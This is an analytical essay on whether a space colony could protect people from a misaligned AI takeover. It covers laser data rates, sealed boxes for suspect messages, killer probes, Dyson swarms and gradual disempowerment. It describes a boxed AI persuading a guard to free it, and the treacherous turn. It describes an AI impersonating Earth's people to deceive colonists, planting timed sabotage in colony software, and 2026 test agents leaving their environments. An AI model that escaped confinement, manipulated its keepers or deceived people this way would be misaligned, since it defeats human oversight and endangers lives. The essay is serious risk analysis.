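An attacker might want to send a whole AI. Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be, but a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in two bytes.

The best evidence on how fast such a file could be sent comes from NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications experiment, which exchanged laser signals with the asteroid-bound spacecraft Psyche between 2023 and 2025. JPL's *NASA's Laser Comms Demo Makes Deep Space Record, Completes First Phase* reports 267 megabits a second at about Mars's closest distance from Earth and up to 8.3 near its farthest. JPL's *NASA's Optical Comms Demo Transmits Data Over 140 Million Miles* reports 25 megabits a second at roughly Mars's average distance. The two slower rates fit the rule that the rate falls with the square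 of the distance, while the highest was the equipment's maximum. Radio links over comparable distances typically carry less than 1 megabit a second, according to IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Presents Operational Results from NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications Project* (2026).

| Link | Megabits per second | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Laser to Earth, Mars's closest distance | 267 | 8.3 hours |
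| Laser to Earth, Mars's average distance | 25 | 3.7 days |
| Laser to Earth, near Mars's farthest distance | 8.3 | 11 days |
| Radio, comparable distances | Under 1 | More than three months |
| Laser from Earth to the spacecraft | 0.0018 | 141 years |

The fast rates are all for data sent to Earth, but this threat would travel from Earth. *Downlink and uplink laser transmitters operational performance* (Wright, 2025) gives the rate from Earth to the spacecraft as 1.8 kilobits a second. That link was slow by design, because Psyche needed only a guiding beam and some commands, while the data it sent back went to a five-metre telescope. A colony that wanted films, software and medical scans from Earth would build a large receiver, and the estimate of days would then be right.

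These times also assume that the laser transmits continuously. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) reports that the experiment sent 13.6 terabits (1.7 terabytes) to Earth in 65 sessions over almost two years. Clouds interrupt a laser and the Earth rotates, so continuous transmission would need stations around the world. But an AI that controlled the planet could presumably build them, and it could wait a few months.

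Keeping the slow link would give colonists only weak protection. At 1.8 kilobits a second, they would receive about 19 megabytes a day, which is enough for a shelf of novels in plain text but not for a large AI. If the colonists' own electronics set that limit, nobody on Earth could raise it by building a brighter laser. But a program written to disable the pumps might fit in a few kilobytes, as could much else that might hurt them. The colonists would also have strong reasons to want a faster link.

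A lack of computing hardware could be a much stronger barrier. An AI model does nothing until a computer runs it, and a terabyte-sized model needs about a terabyte of fast memory, plus the processors and electricity of a small data centre. If the colony's computers can only run pumps, radios and accounting software, an AI sent by laser could not run there. The missing hardware would have to come by ship, which takes months, and colonists can turn a ship away.

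This protection would probably lower s along with c, since the colony would have to do without capable robots and without AI doctors or engineers to make up for its shortage of specialists. It would have to accept these losses long before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

### Whether anyone can make a message safe

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can inspect a message from aliens and be certain that it is harmless to run. Colonists would face much the same problem if they received a long file from a sender who might be cleverer than they are.

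People can print a picture or a page of plain text and study it on paper, where it might still frighten or mislead them but can't infect a computer. But they need a computer to make sense of a complex message. If the sender has compressed the message, it comes with a program for unpacking it. Even TeX, which scientists use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so just displaying a message may mean running the sender's code.

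The usual proposal is to open the message on an isolated machine, but Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI in the message would eventually get out if it had some chance of escape in every period. They imagine a computer in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The message contains an AI that offers to answer questions, and its keepers have to talk to it, since otherwise they had no reason to switch it on. It offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing power, which seems a fair trade. It later learns that a guard's daughter is dying, which it could use to persuade the guard to help it. If the public hears of the AI, some people may demand its release on religious or moral grounds.

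The last step is too hasty. If the chance of escape stays at 1% a month, the chance of an escape within ten years is about 70%. But keepers who destroy the box after a month face only the first 1%, and if they learn enough to halve the monthly chance each month, the total never reaches 2%. The argument shows that the risk isn't zero, which is enough to support the claim about certainty, but a colony could still decide to accept a small risk for something it badly needs. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* (The AZB) reported that AI agents from several developers left their test environments or took unauthorised actions in 2026, so keepers should not assume that even the first month would be safe.

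Hippke and Learned present only two choices for a complex message, to destroy it or to take the risk. They strongly encourage people to read a message from aliens, because they think the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large. The same reasoning can lead colonists to destroy a message from Earth. If a hostile AI has taken Earth, they can no longer presume the sender is friendly, and they should destroy the file. Before the catastrophe, nearly all their mail is honest and they should read it. They need to know whether a hostile AI has taken Earth, but most of their evidence is the messages themselves.

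Digital signatures help a little. Colonists could agree on secret keys with people they trust on Earth and reject anything that lacks the right signature. This would stop forgeries as long as those people kept control of the keys.

### Pressure from Earth

A government on Earth would find it hard to give orders to Mars in an emergency, since the emergency might be over before the order arrived. According to an essay in The Space Review, no single capital could govern distant settlements in the ordinary way, but Earth could keep power over them by controlling access to things they need, such as insurance, fuel depots, permission to dock, and software that somebody else maintains. The G7 countries put similar pressure on Russian oil when they limited access to shipping, finance and insurance.

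Such pressure works better the more a colony depends on Earth. NASA expects to send 5,000 to 6,000 kg of supplies a year so that four people can spend about 30 days on the Moon, according to Glaze and colleagues. Whoever controls the freighters to an outpost like that can dictate terms by cancelling a flight. A colony that can live without Earth has much less to fear from cancelled flights, but it may have given up control of something else, such as its reactor's software.

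The Space Review suggests that future embargoes may work through expired access keys. A colony's water plant, for example, might stop unless its maker on Earth renews a code every year. Colonists who broke off contact would then trigger the lock themselves, because the renewal would never arrive. Distance protects them only if they remove every such lock, or obtain the codes, while relations with Earth are still good.

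### Cutting contact altogether

A colony could switch off its receivers to protect itself from hostile code, forged news and an AI that is good at persuasion, but it would still be exposed to anything already installed in its systems and to arriving ships.

Cutting off contact with Earth would harm a colony immediately, and the harm would grow. The colony would no longer receive software repairs, like the one JPL sent to Voyager 1, or treatments for new diseases. Its science would nearly stop. Earth has something like nine million researchers, and a colony of 10,000 with the same proportion would have about eleven. A short cut-off would be bearable. About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and McBrayer and colleagues expect it to disrupt communications for two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft could carry signals around the Sun, adding about five minutes to the delay,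 but a Mars colony that worried about Earth might prefer to use the disruption to practise being cut off.

The harder problem is deciding in time to cut the link. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would justify cutting it, and that the colony's alarm catches 90% of such catastrophes but goes off falsely in 5% of other years. Then about one alarm in 56 is real. After a dozen false alarms, a council will be slow to act on the next one. An automatic switch would repeatedly cut the colony off needlessly, and somebody on Earth could trigger it deliberately.

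Since a warning can't outrun a transmission, colonists would do better to set a rule in advance than to rely on a quick decision. They could, for example, store every file for 30 days before opening it and read only short plain-text messages at once. If a hostile file left Earth on the first of the month and people there noticed the takeover on the fourth, the colonists would have almost four weeks to delete it. This would give them the head start that Musk hopes to get from the speed of light. However, a surgeon who needs a new program for a patient today would have to wait a month. The rule also fails if the AI stays hidden for more than 30 days, or if it controls all the transmitters and nobody can send the warning.

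A ban on contact with Earth would work only if everyone in the colony obeyed it. Hippke and Learned point out that people cannot contain a message once amateurs can receive it, and an AI with Earth's industry could send a signal strong enough for a small dish to pick up. Suppose that each of 10,000 colonists has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of opening a forbidden link to Earth, out of curiosity or homesickness, or because a parent is ill. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% in one year and 86% over twenty years.

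Isolation looks more promising with several colonies. If each of ten colonies has a 70% chance of falling, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fall is about 3%. But colonies that bought the same processors from the same factory would not be independent, even if they cut off all communication.

### From the Moon to another star

| Destination | One-way signal | Journey |
|---|---|---|
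| Moon | 1.3 seconds | About 3 days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | Usually 6 to 12 months |
| Outer planets | 35 minutes (Jupiter at its closest) to about 4 hours (Neptune) | Years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | About 74,000 years at Voyager 1's speed |

Distance would do little to protect a colony on the Moon. Glaze and colleagues expect total lags of up to 14 seconds for astronauts there, which would make conversation awkward but still allow remote control of many machines. The trip takes three days, so people infected with many diseases could arrive before showing symptoms. Data can travel quickly too. In a 2013 test, NASA sent 20 megabits a second by laser from Earth to a satellite orbiting the Moon, according to *Retrofitting FSO Systems in Existing RF Infrastructure* (2021). At that rate, a terabyte would take under five days. Lunar colonists would have to create nearly all their own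 barriers, for instance by making every arriving crew wait in orbit for months.

Settling the outer Solar System would add years of warning against ships and make live control from Earth impractical. Voyager 1 took 18 months to reach Jupiter and more than three years to reach Saturn. Software could still reach a settlement there within hours. The settlement would also be harder to build. Sunlight at Saturn is about a ninetieth as strong as at Earth, so the settlers would need nuclear power. If they took a century longer than Martians to become independent, their settlement would have a lower c but also a lower s in the meantime.

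Distance becomes a serious obstacle to data only between stars. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away (Popular Science, *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*). The laser link that sent 25 megabits a second from Mars's average distance would deliver about one bit every 21 minutes from there, by the inverse-square rule, if anyone could detect it against the starlight. A terabyte would take more than 300 million years. A civilisation with a whole planet's resources could build far more powerful transmitters and might also send ships, but it would have to stay motivated for a very long time.

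## Sudden takeover by a misaligned AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the takeover argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He also argues that almost any goal would give the machine reasons to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. If people use the same resources or might switch the machine off, it has a reason to get them out of the way, even if it isn't hostile to them.

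SuperSummary, a study guide, outlines the four phases of Bostrom's scenario. Researchers build a seed AI. It improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. It then secretly escapes its confinement and deploys advanced technologies. Finally, it openly eliminates opposition and uses Earth's resources for its own goals. Bostrom adds that a weak AI with bad goals would behave well, because good behavior is the best way to get released. He calls the moment when it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". Colonists who had worked with Earth's AI for thirty years without trouble would therefore have learned little about what it would do after a takeover.

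In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In an online supplement to the book, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the AI would most likely consume Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty and is more like shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

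Other writers doubt several steps of this argument. A review in Lawfare considers it unproven, partly because nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its desires as they are. Neither tendency is a general drive to acquire matter and energy. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance closer to 50% than 99%.

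Doubt about whether an AI would win mostly lowers p, the chance that a takeover happens. Gallow's doubt also lowers c, the chance that the takeover reaches a colony, because an AI with no general drive to acquire resources has less reason to leave Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned AI would leave Earth. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares tells a parable in which a new superintelligence burns everyone on Earth for fuel, strips hydrogen out of the Sun and spreads at close to the speed of light. It takes apart other stars, including some with young alien civilisations around them. An AI like that would reach Mars very early in its expansion.

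Garrett is more optimistic about distance, arguing that the threats from AI become less severe once people and AI no longer share the same limited space. If a misaligned AI takes over one planet, people on the others may survive and immediately learn from the failure. But in discussing the search for aliens, he also writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread through the galaxy. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the machines that took over the first planet would find it easier to reach the second than the settlers did.

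### Why an AI might act against a colony

An AI that controlled all of Earth would need very little that a colony of 10,000 people owns. It would have more reason to want the planet the colony is on. Mars has about a ninth of Earth's mass, so an AI that wanted as much matter as possible would eventually use Mars too, though probably after using what was closer.

The AI might harm the colony sooner by taking its sunlight. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, which would leave little light for Earth unless the AI deliberately let some through. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but they argue that the AI would still need a reason to spare it, just as you don't keep forty-one stones in your house even though you easily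 could. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth's share of the sunlight is equivalent to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which he won't send you just because he can afford to.

Mars is smaller than Earth and farther from the Sun, so it catches only about one part in 18 billion of the Sun's light. In Yudkowsky's comparison of sunlight to Bernard Arnault's fortune, that share is worth about $9. If Yudkowsky is right that the small size of the share is irrelevant, Mars is no safer for needing less. Collectors close to the Sun would darken Mars as well as Earth, and a settlement that relied on greenhouses and solar cells would freeze without being attacked, unless it had nuclear power.

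An AI might also act against a colony because of what the colonists could build. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI may see people as a source of threats even if they don't want to compete with it, especially because they could build a rival superintelligence. This motive would apply from the start and might be strongest then, when the AI's lead over potential rivals would be smallest. Its interest in Mars as raw material could take decades to matter.

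An AI that fears a rival wouldn't have to kill anyone, though. It could take over the colony's computers and watch for attempts to build more. One reply, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them all while they try to subvert the monitors. That is plausible for eight billion people spread over a planet, but less so for 10,000 people in a few sealed buildings whose air comes from machines the AI could control. Being monitored rather than killed would matter a great deal to the colonists, but it doesn't change c, because a colony under an AI's supervision counts as captured.

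A city with a chip factory and a research laboratory might build a rival superintelligence, so the industry that would let colonists do something about Earth also gives an AI its best reason to stop them. An AI has little reason to fear a village of 110 farmers with iron tools, because they can't build a superintelligence.

### Probes, machines and lies

Attacking a colony is easier for an AI than building it was for people, because a weapon doesn't need the air, food, shielding or gentle landing that settlers need. The weapon can be a lump of iron with a small engine and a computer. If it weighs one tonne and hits a building at 10 km per second, it releases about as much energy as 12 tonnes of TNT.

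The months of warning give colonists an advantage over people on Earth, whom a missile can reach in half an hour. But the colonists have to stop nearly every incoming object. If their defenses have a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. An AI with Earth's factories could send 500, and if they all failed, it could try again at the next launch window.

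The AI might also send machines that multiply on arrival. Such a machine would need considerable intelligence on board, since nobody could steer it, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats AI as a requirement for probes of this kind. That requirement is a serious obstacle for human engineers today but would hardly hinder a superintelligence.

A misaligned AI could attack a colony through machines already there. If it planned the takeover in advance, it could program those machines to act on a set date, at the same moment as the machines on Earth. They would not need to wait for a signal, so the colonists would have no warning. This would work only if the AI, or something it controlled, had written or updated the colony's software before the takeover. That seems quite likely for a colony that buys its software from Earth, given how much code AI systems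 already write.

Deception may be easier still. An AI that has taken over Earth could impersonate the people who used to write to the colony, answering questions from mission control, sending family news and keeping cargo ships coming. The colonists would go on accepting parts and programs without knowing that people no longer controlled Earth. Holding files for a month, or refusing to run them, would help only against threats sent as messages, and only if the colonists kept doing it while everything seemed normal.

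The Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* suggests how an AI without a body could take over. It describes a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to take down civilisation using only the internet. Such a population would be a cause for concern even if none of its members were a genius, and so would a large number of AIs with only human abilities. A space colony would face almost exactly this situation. Its attackers would be on another planet and would outnumber the colonists many times over, and the colonists' main advantage would be their slow link to Earth.

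### Whether an AI would pursue people who hide

Few people who worry about AI have expected a colony to help much. In an older debate collected in Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate x-risk*, one participant thought a colony would be useful against pandemics and nuclear war but "about as useful as a warm scarf" against AI. Another had heard no significant disagreement with the claim about AI.

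One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged Ord's view that AI risk is almost completely correlated between planets. The writer argued that a misaligned AI traveling as information can only reach settlements that receive the transmission. With many settlements, some would surely cut themselves off, perhaps because their founders had left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or because they wanted to protect humanity from exactly this danger. Not all would succeed, but if enough tried, a few would survive, and that would be enough to preserve humanity. The writer granted that an AI could still send weapons, but thought it would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers across the solar system, and that distance would favor the defenders.

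A critic replied that an AI doesn't need a receiver if it can send a killer probe, which is far easier to send than a human colony. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years, so no colony in the solar system would be very far away. Space settlements would also be more fragile than towns on Earth. The critic also asked why an AI would kill the Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact with outsiders. If it would kill them because it wants every available resource for computing, it would have the same reason to destroy a colony on Pluto. If it has no such reason, the Sentinelese would survive too, and humanity wouldn't need the colony to avoid extinction.

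The critic is right about the means, since a colony that could keep out everything an AI might send would have to be much stronger than any yet proposed. The critic is only half right about motive. An AI with no interest in someone on an island near India could still kill them with a pathogen meant for others, or by warming the sea with waste heat from its factories. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that even an AI with modest needs would probably kill people incidentally, because they are "at ground zero". A colony on Pluto would not be, so some AIs would kill everyone on Earth, including hermits, without harming the colony. Distance protects colonists from such incidental harm for as long as the AI stays near Earth, but does very little against an AI that intends to get rid of them.

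How much this is worth depends on which kind of AI is more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is already in the colony's machines or gets in by message. If it isn't, there is a chance m that it decides to use force, and force works 95% of the time. Then

c = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.95m).

With m = 0.95, c is about 0.92, which fits Ord's phrase "almost completely correlated". With m = 0.3, c is about 0.43. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that Ord's ranking requires the AI to be able to destroy a colony and almost certainly want to.

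### If the AI doesn't care about distant people

The most direct way for a colony to survive is for the AI to ignore it. The AI would do so only if it could meet its needs without expanding as far as the colony and did not see the colonists as a threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to have only needs that can be fully satisfied. A person can get enough oxygen, but nothing in particular satisfies their desire for a better world, so a person with both desires always wants more. An AI with many goals would stop wanting more only if every one of them could be fully satisfied. In their example, even an AI that wants only to have a particular car painted red could spend more energy on making sure that the car is red, and on building defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

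The argument proves less than it seems to, because it assumes that the AI will do whatever it takes for a tiny gain, as long as nothing better is available. People don't generally behave like this. Most of us check that the stove is off once or twice and then leave the house, because past some point we stop caring about the remaining risk. Nobody knows whether training would give an AI a similar limit.

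Even an AI with modest goals might expand into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an AI that wanted only to preserve knowledge or reduce risks to itself would still have good reasons to send out quiet probes and small seeds of industry. The paper is responding to Popov's suggestion that AI would not expand into space because it would lack the human taste for prestige, and it accepts that AI may have no use for flags and heroic crews. A quiet probe could be harmless to a colony, or the AI could be using it to check whether anyone is building a rival.

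The AI might also care about people a little. Many people who expect a takeover don't expect extinction, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a slight preference for their survival would be enough. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity may well be kept alive on a small share of resources but never regain power. An AI with that preference would probably spare people on Earth too, in which case a colony would add little to the number of survivors. The colony would prevent extinction only if the AI, out of indifference, killed everyone on Earth but left the colonists alive.

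Even so, the colonists could do nothing for Earth. The AI would still control it and would grow more powerful every year, and any attempt to retake it would give the AI the reason to attack them that it had lacked. The colonists could survive by staying small and quiet, but they could recover Earth only if the AI left, changed its mind or agreed to a bargain, none of which they would control.

### If the AI breaks down

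An AI could conceivably kill everyone on Earth and then fail. Elon Musk raised something like this possibility on December 1. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he questioned whether artificial superintelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable and suggested that humans could be a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable.

The AI would have to be powerful enough to kill eight billion people but unable to keep itself running without them. This is conceivable, because killing people with an engineered virus, one of Garrett's examples, needs only a small laboratory. Running a data center for fifty years needs power stations, mines, chip factories, trucks and the machines that repair the trucks. If an AI released a virus before it had enough robots, its power would start to fail within days or weeks. Its spare processors might last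 a few years, and then, like a colony that no longer received supply ships, it would run out of parts it couldn't make.

A careful AI would wait to attack until it no longer needed people. A catastrophe that destroyed both humanity and the AI would therefore require a mistake, an AI that didn't care about its own future, or an accident. Garrett describes one such accident, in which states give AI systems control over weapons and the machines decide so quickly that a conflict becomes a nuclear war that ends both human and artificial civilisation. These possibilities are fairly unlikely for a superintelligence but less so for a cruder system. A colony would be most valuable in this kind of catastrophe because no hostile AI would be left to attack it.

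The colonists would first have to know that the AI had stopped. Suppose that after Earth goes silent, they think it equally likely that the AI is broken and that it is hiding, and that a hiding AI would have a 10% chance each year of doing something they could detect. If they detect nothing for twenty years, the chance that it is hiding falls from 50% to about 11%. But a hiding superintelligence might have almost no chance of giving itself away, in which case they would learn almost nothing from twenty years of silence.

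If the colonists decided to return to Earth, they would need a ship that could leave Mars and land on Earth, people who could live in nearly three times the gravity they grew up with, and some protection against any virus that survived in animals or freezers. They would also have to be careful about what they switched on, because copies of the AI could remain on drives in thousands of dead data centers. An engineer who restored power to one of them to recover a medical library might restart the AI. The colonists would do better to bring their own computers and wipe or destroy the old ones, even if they lost much of Earth's records.

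None of this needs to happen quickly. Earth would still have air, water, soil and an enormous amount of refined metal. A city of a million people could probably send an expedition within a generation, while a village would first need the centuries of development that Salotti expects. Of the four cases, this one is the most likely to have a recovery chance, r, well above zero.

### If the takeover is only partial

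An AI might take control of one country, or of most of the world's networks, without defeating everyone. That would mean it had no decisive advantage, it acted too early, or several AIs were fighting one another and some were still on our side. Lawfare asks whether a misaligned AI would actually win, which leaves all three possibilities open.

Here the colony isn't humanity's last refuge, since free people still live on Earth, but it could become one if they later lost. It could also help them win, though not by sending soldiers. The most useful thing it could send might be information that the AI had no chance to alter, such as clean copies of software from before the takeover, chip designs, or records of who had signed what. People on Earth would need a way to check that the messages really came from the colony, because the AI would be forging them.

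A partial takeover may not stay partial for long. If the AI starts with a tenth of the world's industry and doubles it every year, while everyone else doubles theirs every two years, it catches up in a little over six years. Everyone else starts with nine times as much industry as the AI, but that ratio halves every two years. People could prevent this by destroying the AI's power stations and factories, or by growing just as fast themselves, which would probably mean relying on AI that they trusted. Most of the fighting and decision-making would happen without a Mars colony, because ships take most of a year to reach Earth from Mars, and a colony that is not yet independent would be losing its own supplies at the same time.

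### If the colony has an AI that it can trust

Colonists with a superintelligence that did what they wanted could use it to inspect incoming files, design defenses and make up for having so few engineers. Some of the Forum's defenders of isolated settlements rely on this, expecting the settlements to have superintelligences that would help them keep out messages from the rest of the solar system.

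It is hard to see where the colonists would get a trustworthy superintelligence. If developers on Earth knew how to build one before the takeover, people on Earth would have had it too, and it would have failed to protect them. If nobody on Earth knew, a colony's handful of researchers would have to solve a problem that all of Earth's researchers had not. Garrett hopes that other worlds would immediately learn from the first one's failure. The colonists would learn that a certain way of building AI is fatal, which is valuable, but they still wouldn't know a way that works. They would have little time to find one, and a mistake would create a second hostile AI in the colony.

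The colonists might get around this if a developer had found the right method shortly before the takeover, too late to use it on Earth, and sent it to them. Or they might make do with a weaker AI that was reliable because it was limited. It could help them hold out against the AI on Earth, but not defeat it. In either case, their AI must have a different origin from the one that took over Earth, or it would very likely share the same flaw.

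A colony with a trustworthy superintelligence would also be the kind of rival that an AI has most reason to destroy. The superintelligence would therefore have to be ready, and strong enough to resist an attack, before the AI on Earth noticed it. Recovery would require still more power, enough either to force the AI off Earth or to make a fight so damaging that the AI preferred to bargain.

### Whether the colony could catch up

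Power here means something like industrial capacity, the ability to produce machines, energy and computers. If a colony starts with a millionth of Earth's capacity and Earth's doesn't grow, the colony needs about 20 doublings to catch up, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With self-replicating industry that doubles every year, this would take about 20 years.

But an AI that has taken Earth would probably not stand still. If Earth's industry doubles every E years and the colony's every C years, the colony draws level after a time t given by

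t × (1/C − 1/E) = log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9.

| Colony doubles every | Earth doubles every | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never | 20 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 40 years |
| 1 year | 13 months | About 260 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | Never |
| 2 years | 1 year | Never, and the gap widens |

The colony has to grow faster than the AI on Earth for a long time, and there is no obvious reason why it would. The same physics limits both, and the AI would have more computers to design better factories, plus a planet with air, oceans and existing roads.

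Waste heat could limit an AI's growth on Earth, which might help a colony catch up. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. After about 13 more doublings in energy use, the waste heat from industry would equal all that sunlight, and the planet would be far too hot for people and inconvenient for machines. An AI that never left Earth might therefore stop there. The colony could still match it, but would need about 33 doublings instead of 20. However, an AI with that much industry could easily build in space, and the colony would then be competing with it for the rest of the solar system.

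### Taking a planet apart

How quickly an AI could expand into space is the least certain part of this scenario. The most detailed estimate comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how a civilisation could launch probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would need a large share of the Sun's output, so they worked out how automated machines could dismantle Mercury and build a Dyson swarm from the pieces. They weren't writing about hostile AI, but an AI could use the same method for its own purposes.

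The calculation uses five assumptions. The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch into power delivered back to the planet. A tenth of this power throws material into space, while the rest goes into processing it or is lost. Turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Half of the planet's mass is suitable for building them. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

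The swarm in the paper grows several hundredfold in each five-year cycle, though people who discuss the paper sometimes treat five years as the doubling time. A square kilometer of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun catches about 9 billion watts. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable power lifts rock off Mercury. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine million joules, so the first square kilometer can raise some 34 kg a second, or around 5 billion kg in five years. Half of that becomes new collectors at about 4 kg per square meter, which makes nearly 700 square kilometers. At that rate, the swarm needs about six cycles to surround the Sun, which is roughly where the 31 years come from.

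How quickly an AI could expand in space depends heavily on how fast its machines double. Suppose an AI has a million tonnes (10⁹ kg) of self-replicating machines in space and wants to turn all of Mercury, roughly 10²³ kg, into more of them. Their mass would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 47 doublings. That would take about four years at one doubling a month, 47 years at one a year, and 235 years at one every five years.

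Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock even once, so these doubling times are guesses. Heat is another problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a worry about how to cool Mercury's core, and thequantummilkman considers the temperatures their plan would involve in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. A rough estimate suggests that the worry is serious. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is only a tenth of the energy delivered, and just 1% of the energy delivered ends up as heat on the planet, a surface as large as Mercury's at 1,000 kelvin would need about 1,300 years to radiate that heat away. Finishing in four years would take radiators with over 300 times the planet's surface area, or machines that can work on boiling ground.

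An AI could avoid part of this by mining asteroids, which are cold and have a lot of surface for their mass, but the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% as much material as Mercury. A shortage of rare elements could also slow the AI's growth. Mirrors can be made almost entirely from iron, which is plentiful on Mercury, but computers and motors need rarer elements. If every tonne of machinery needs 10 grams of some element and the rock contains one gram per tonne, the AI has to process ten tonnes of rock for each tonne of machines, which lengthens its doubling time.

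These limits would mostly affect the later doublings, and a colony would be in danger long before then. If the AI's million tonnes of industry doubled every month, it would reach a trillion tonnes in 20 months, about the weight of everything people have ever built on Earth. Heat would hardly limit its growth by then. A colony that began a year later with the same million tonnes and doubled as fast would have 1/4,096 as much industry as the AI for as long as both kept growing.

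## Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it. On its account, institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people take them up. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but these powers count for more when people could also refuse to cooperate. Once AI does the work more cheaply, institutions can run without most people and may slowly stop serving them.

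Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps its human accountants loses business to one that replaces them. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its tax revenue from the owners of machines and becomes more responsive to what they want. AI produces more of what people read and watch, including arguments for handing more decisions to AI. Each loss of human influence makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and voters who have come to see human judgement as a safety risk won't object.

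David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks the early years could be pleasant, with cheap services and luxury apartments. He expects the situation to become frightening once the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy is scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

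Oil states are a rough precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that rulers funded by oil have less reason to look after their citizens, and that rulers funded by taxes from AI would too. The paper exaggerates by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

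### Who would lose control

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough, he argues that people who stop earning wages can still own the machines and live on the profits, with AI investing for them. If AIs come to earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects the main danger to be misaligned AI or a small group with nearly all the power, and guesses that everyone losing control to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely.

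Duvenaud considers ownership a weak protection. English landowners before the Industrial Revolution had land and political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. The kings fit his argument less well, though, because they lost power partly by force. Their opponents beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove James II from the throne in 1688.

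Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios more broadly because in them feedback only ever makes things worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives.

Neither objection should reassure colonists much. If Davidson is right, some humans stay in control, but they probably live on Earth and may own the colony's machines. The colonists would then lose control of their own affairs even though humanity as a whole did not. If Jedlička is right, colonists would at least learn from the conflict on Earth that something was wrong, but the conflict might also stop the supply ships before the colony could do without them.

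Some people would not want a refuge from gradual disempowerment. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, since few people regret that the aristocracy lost its influence through industrialisation. That case differs because the aristocrats lost their influence to other people, and their grandchildren could still get jobs and vote.

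### Why a colony might automate first

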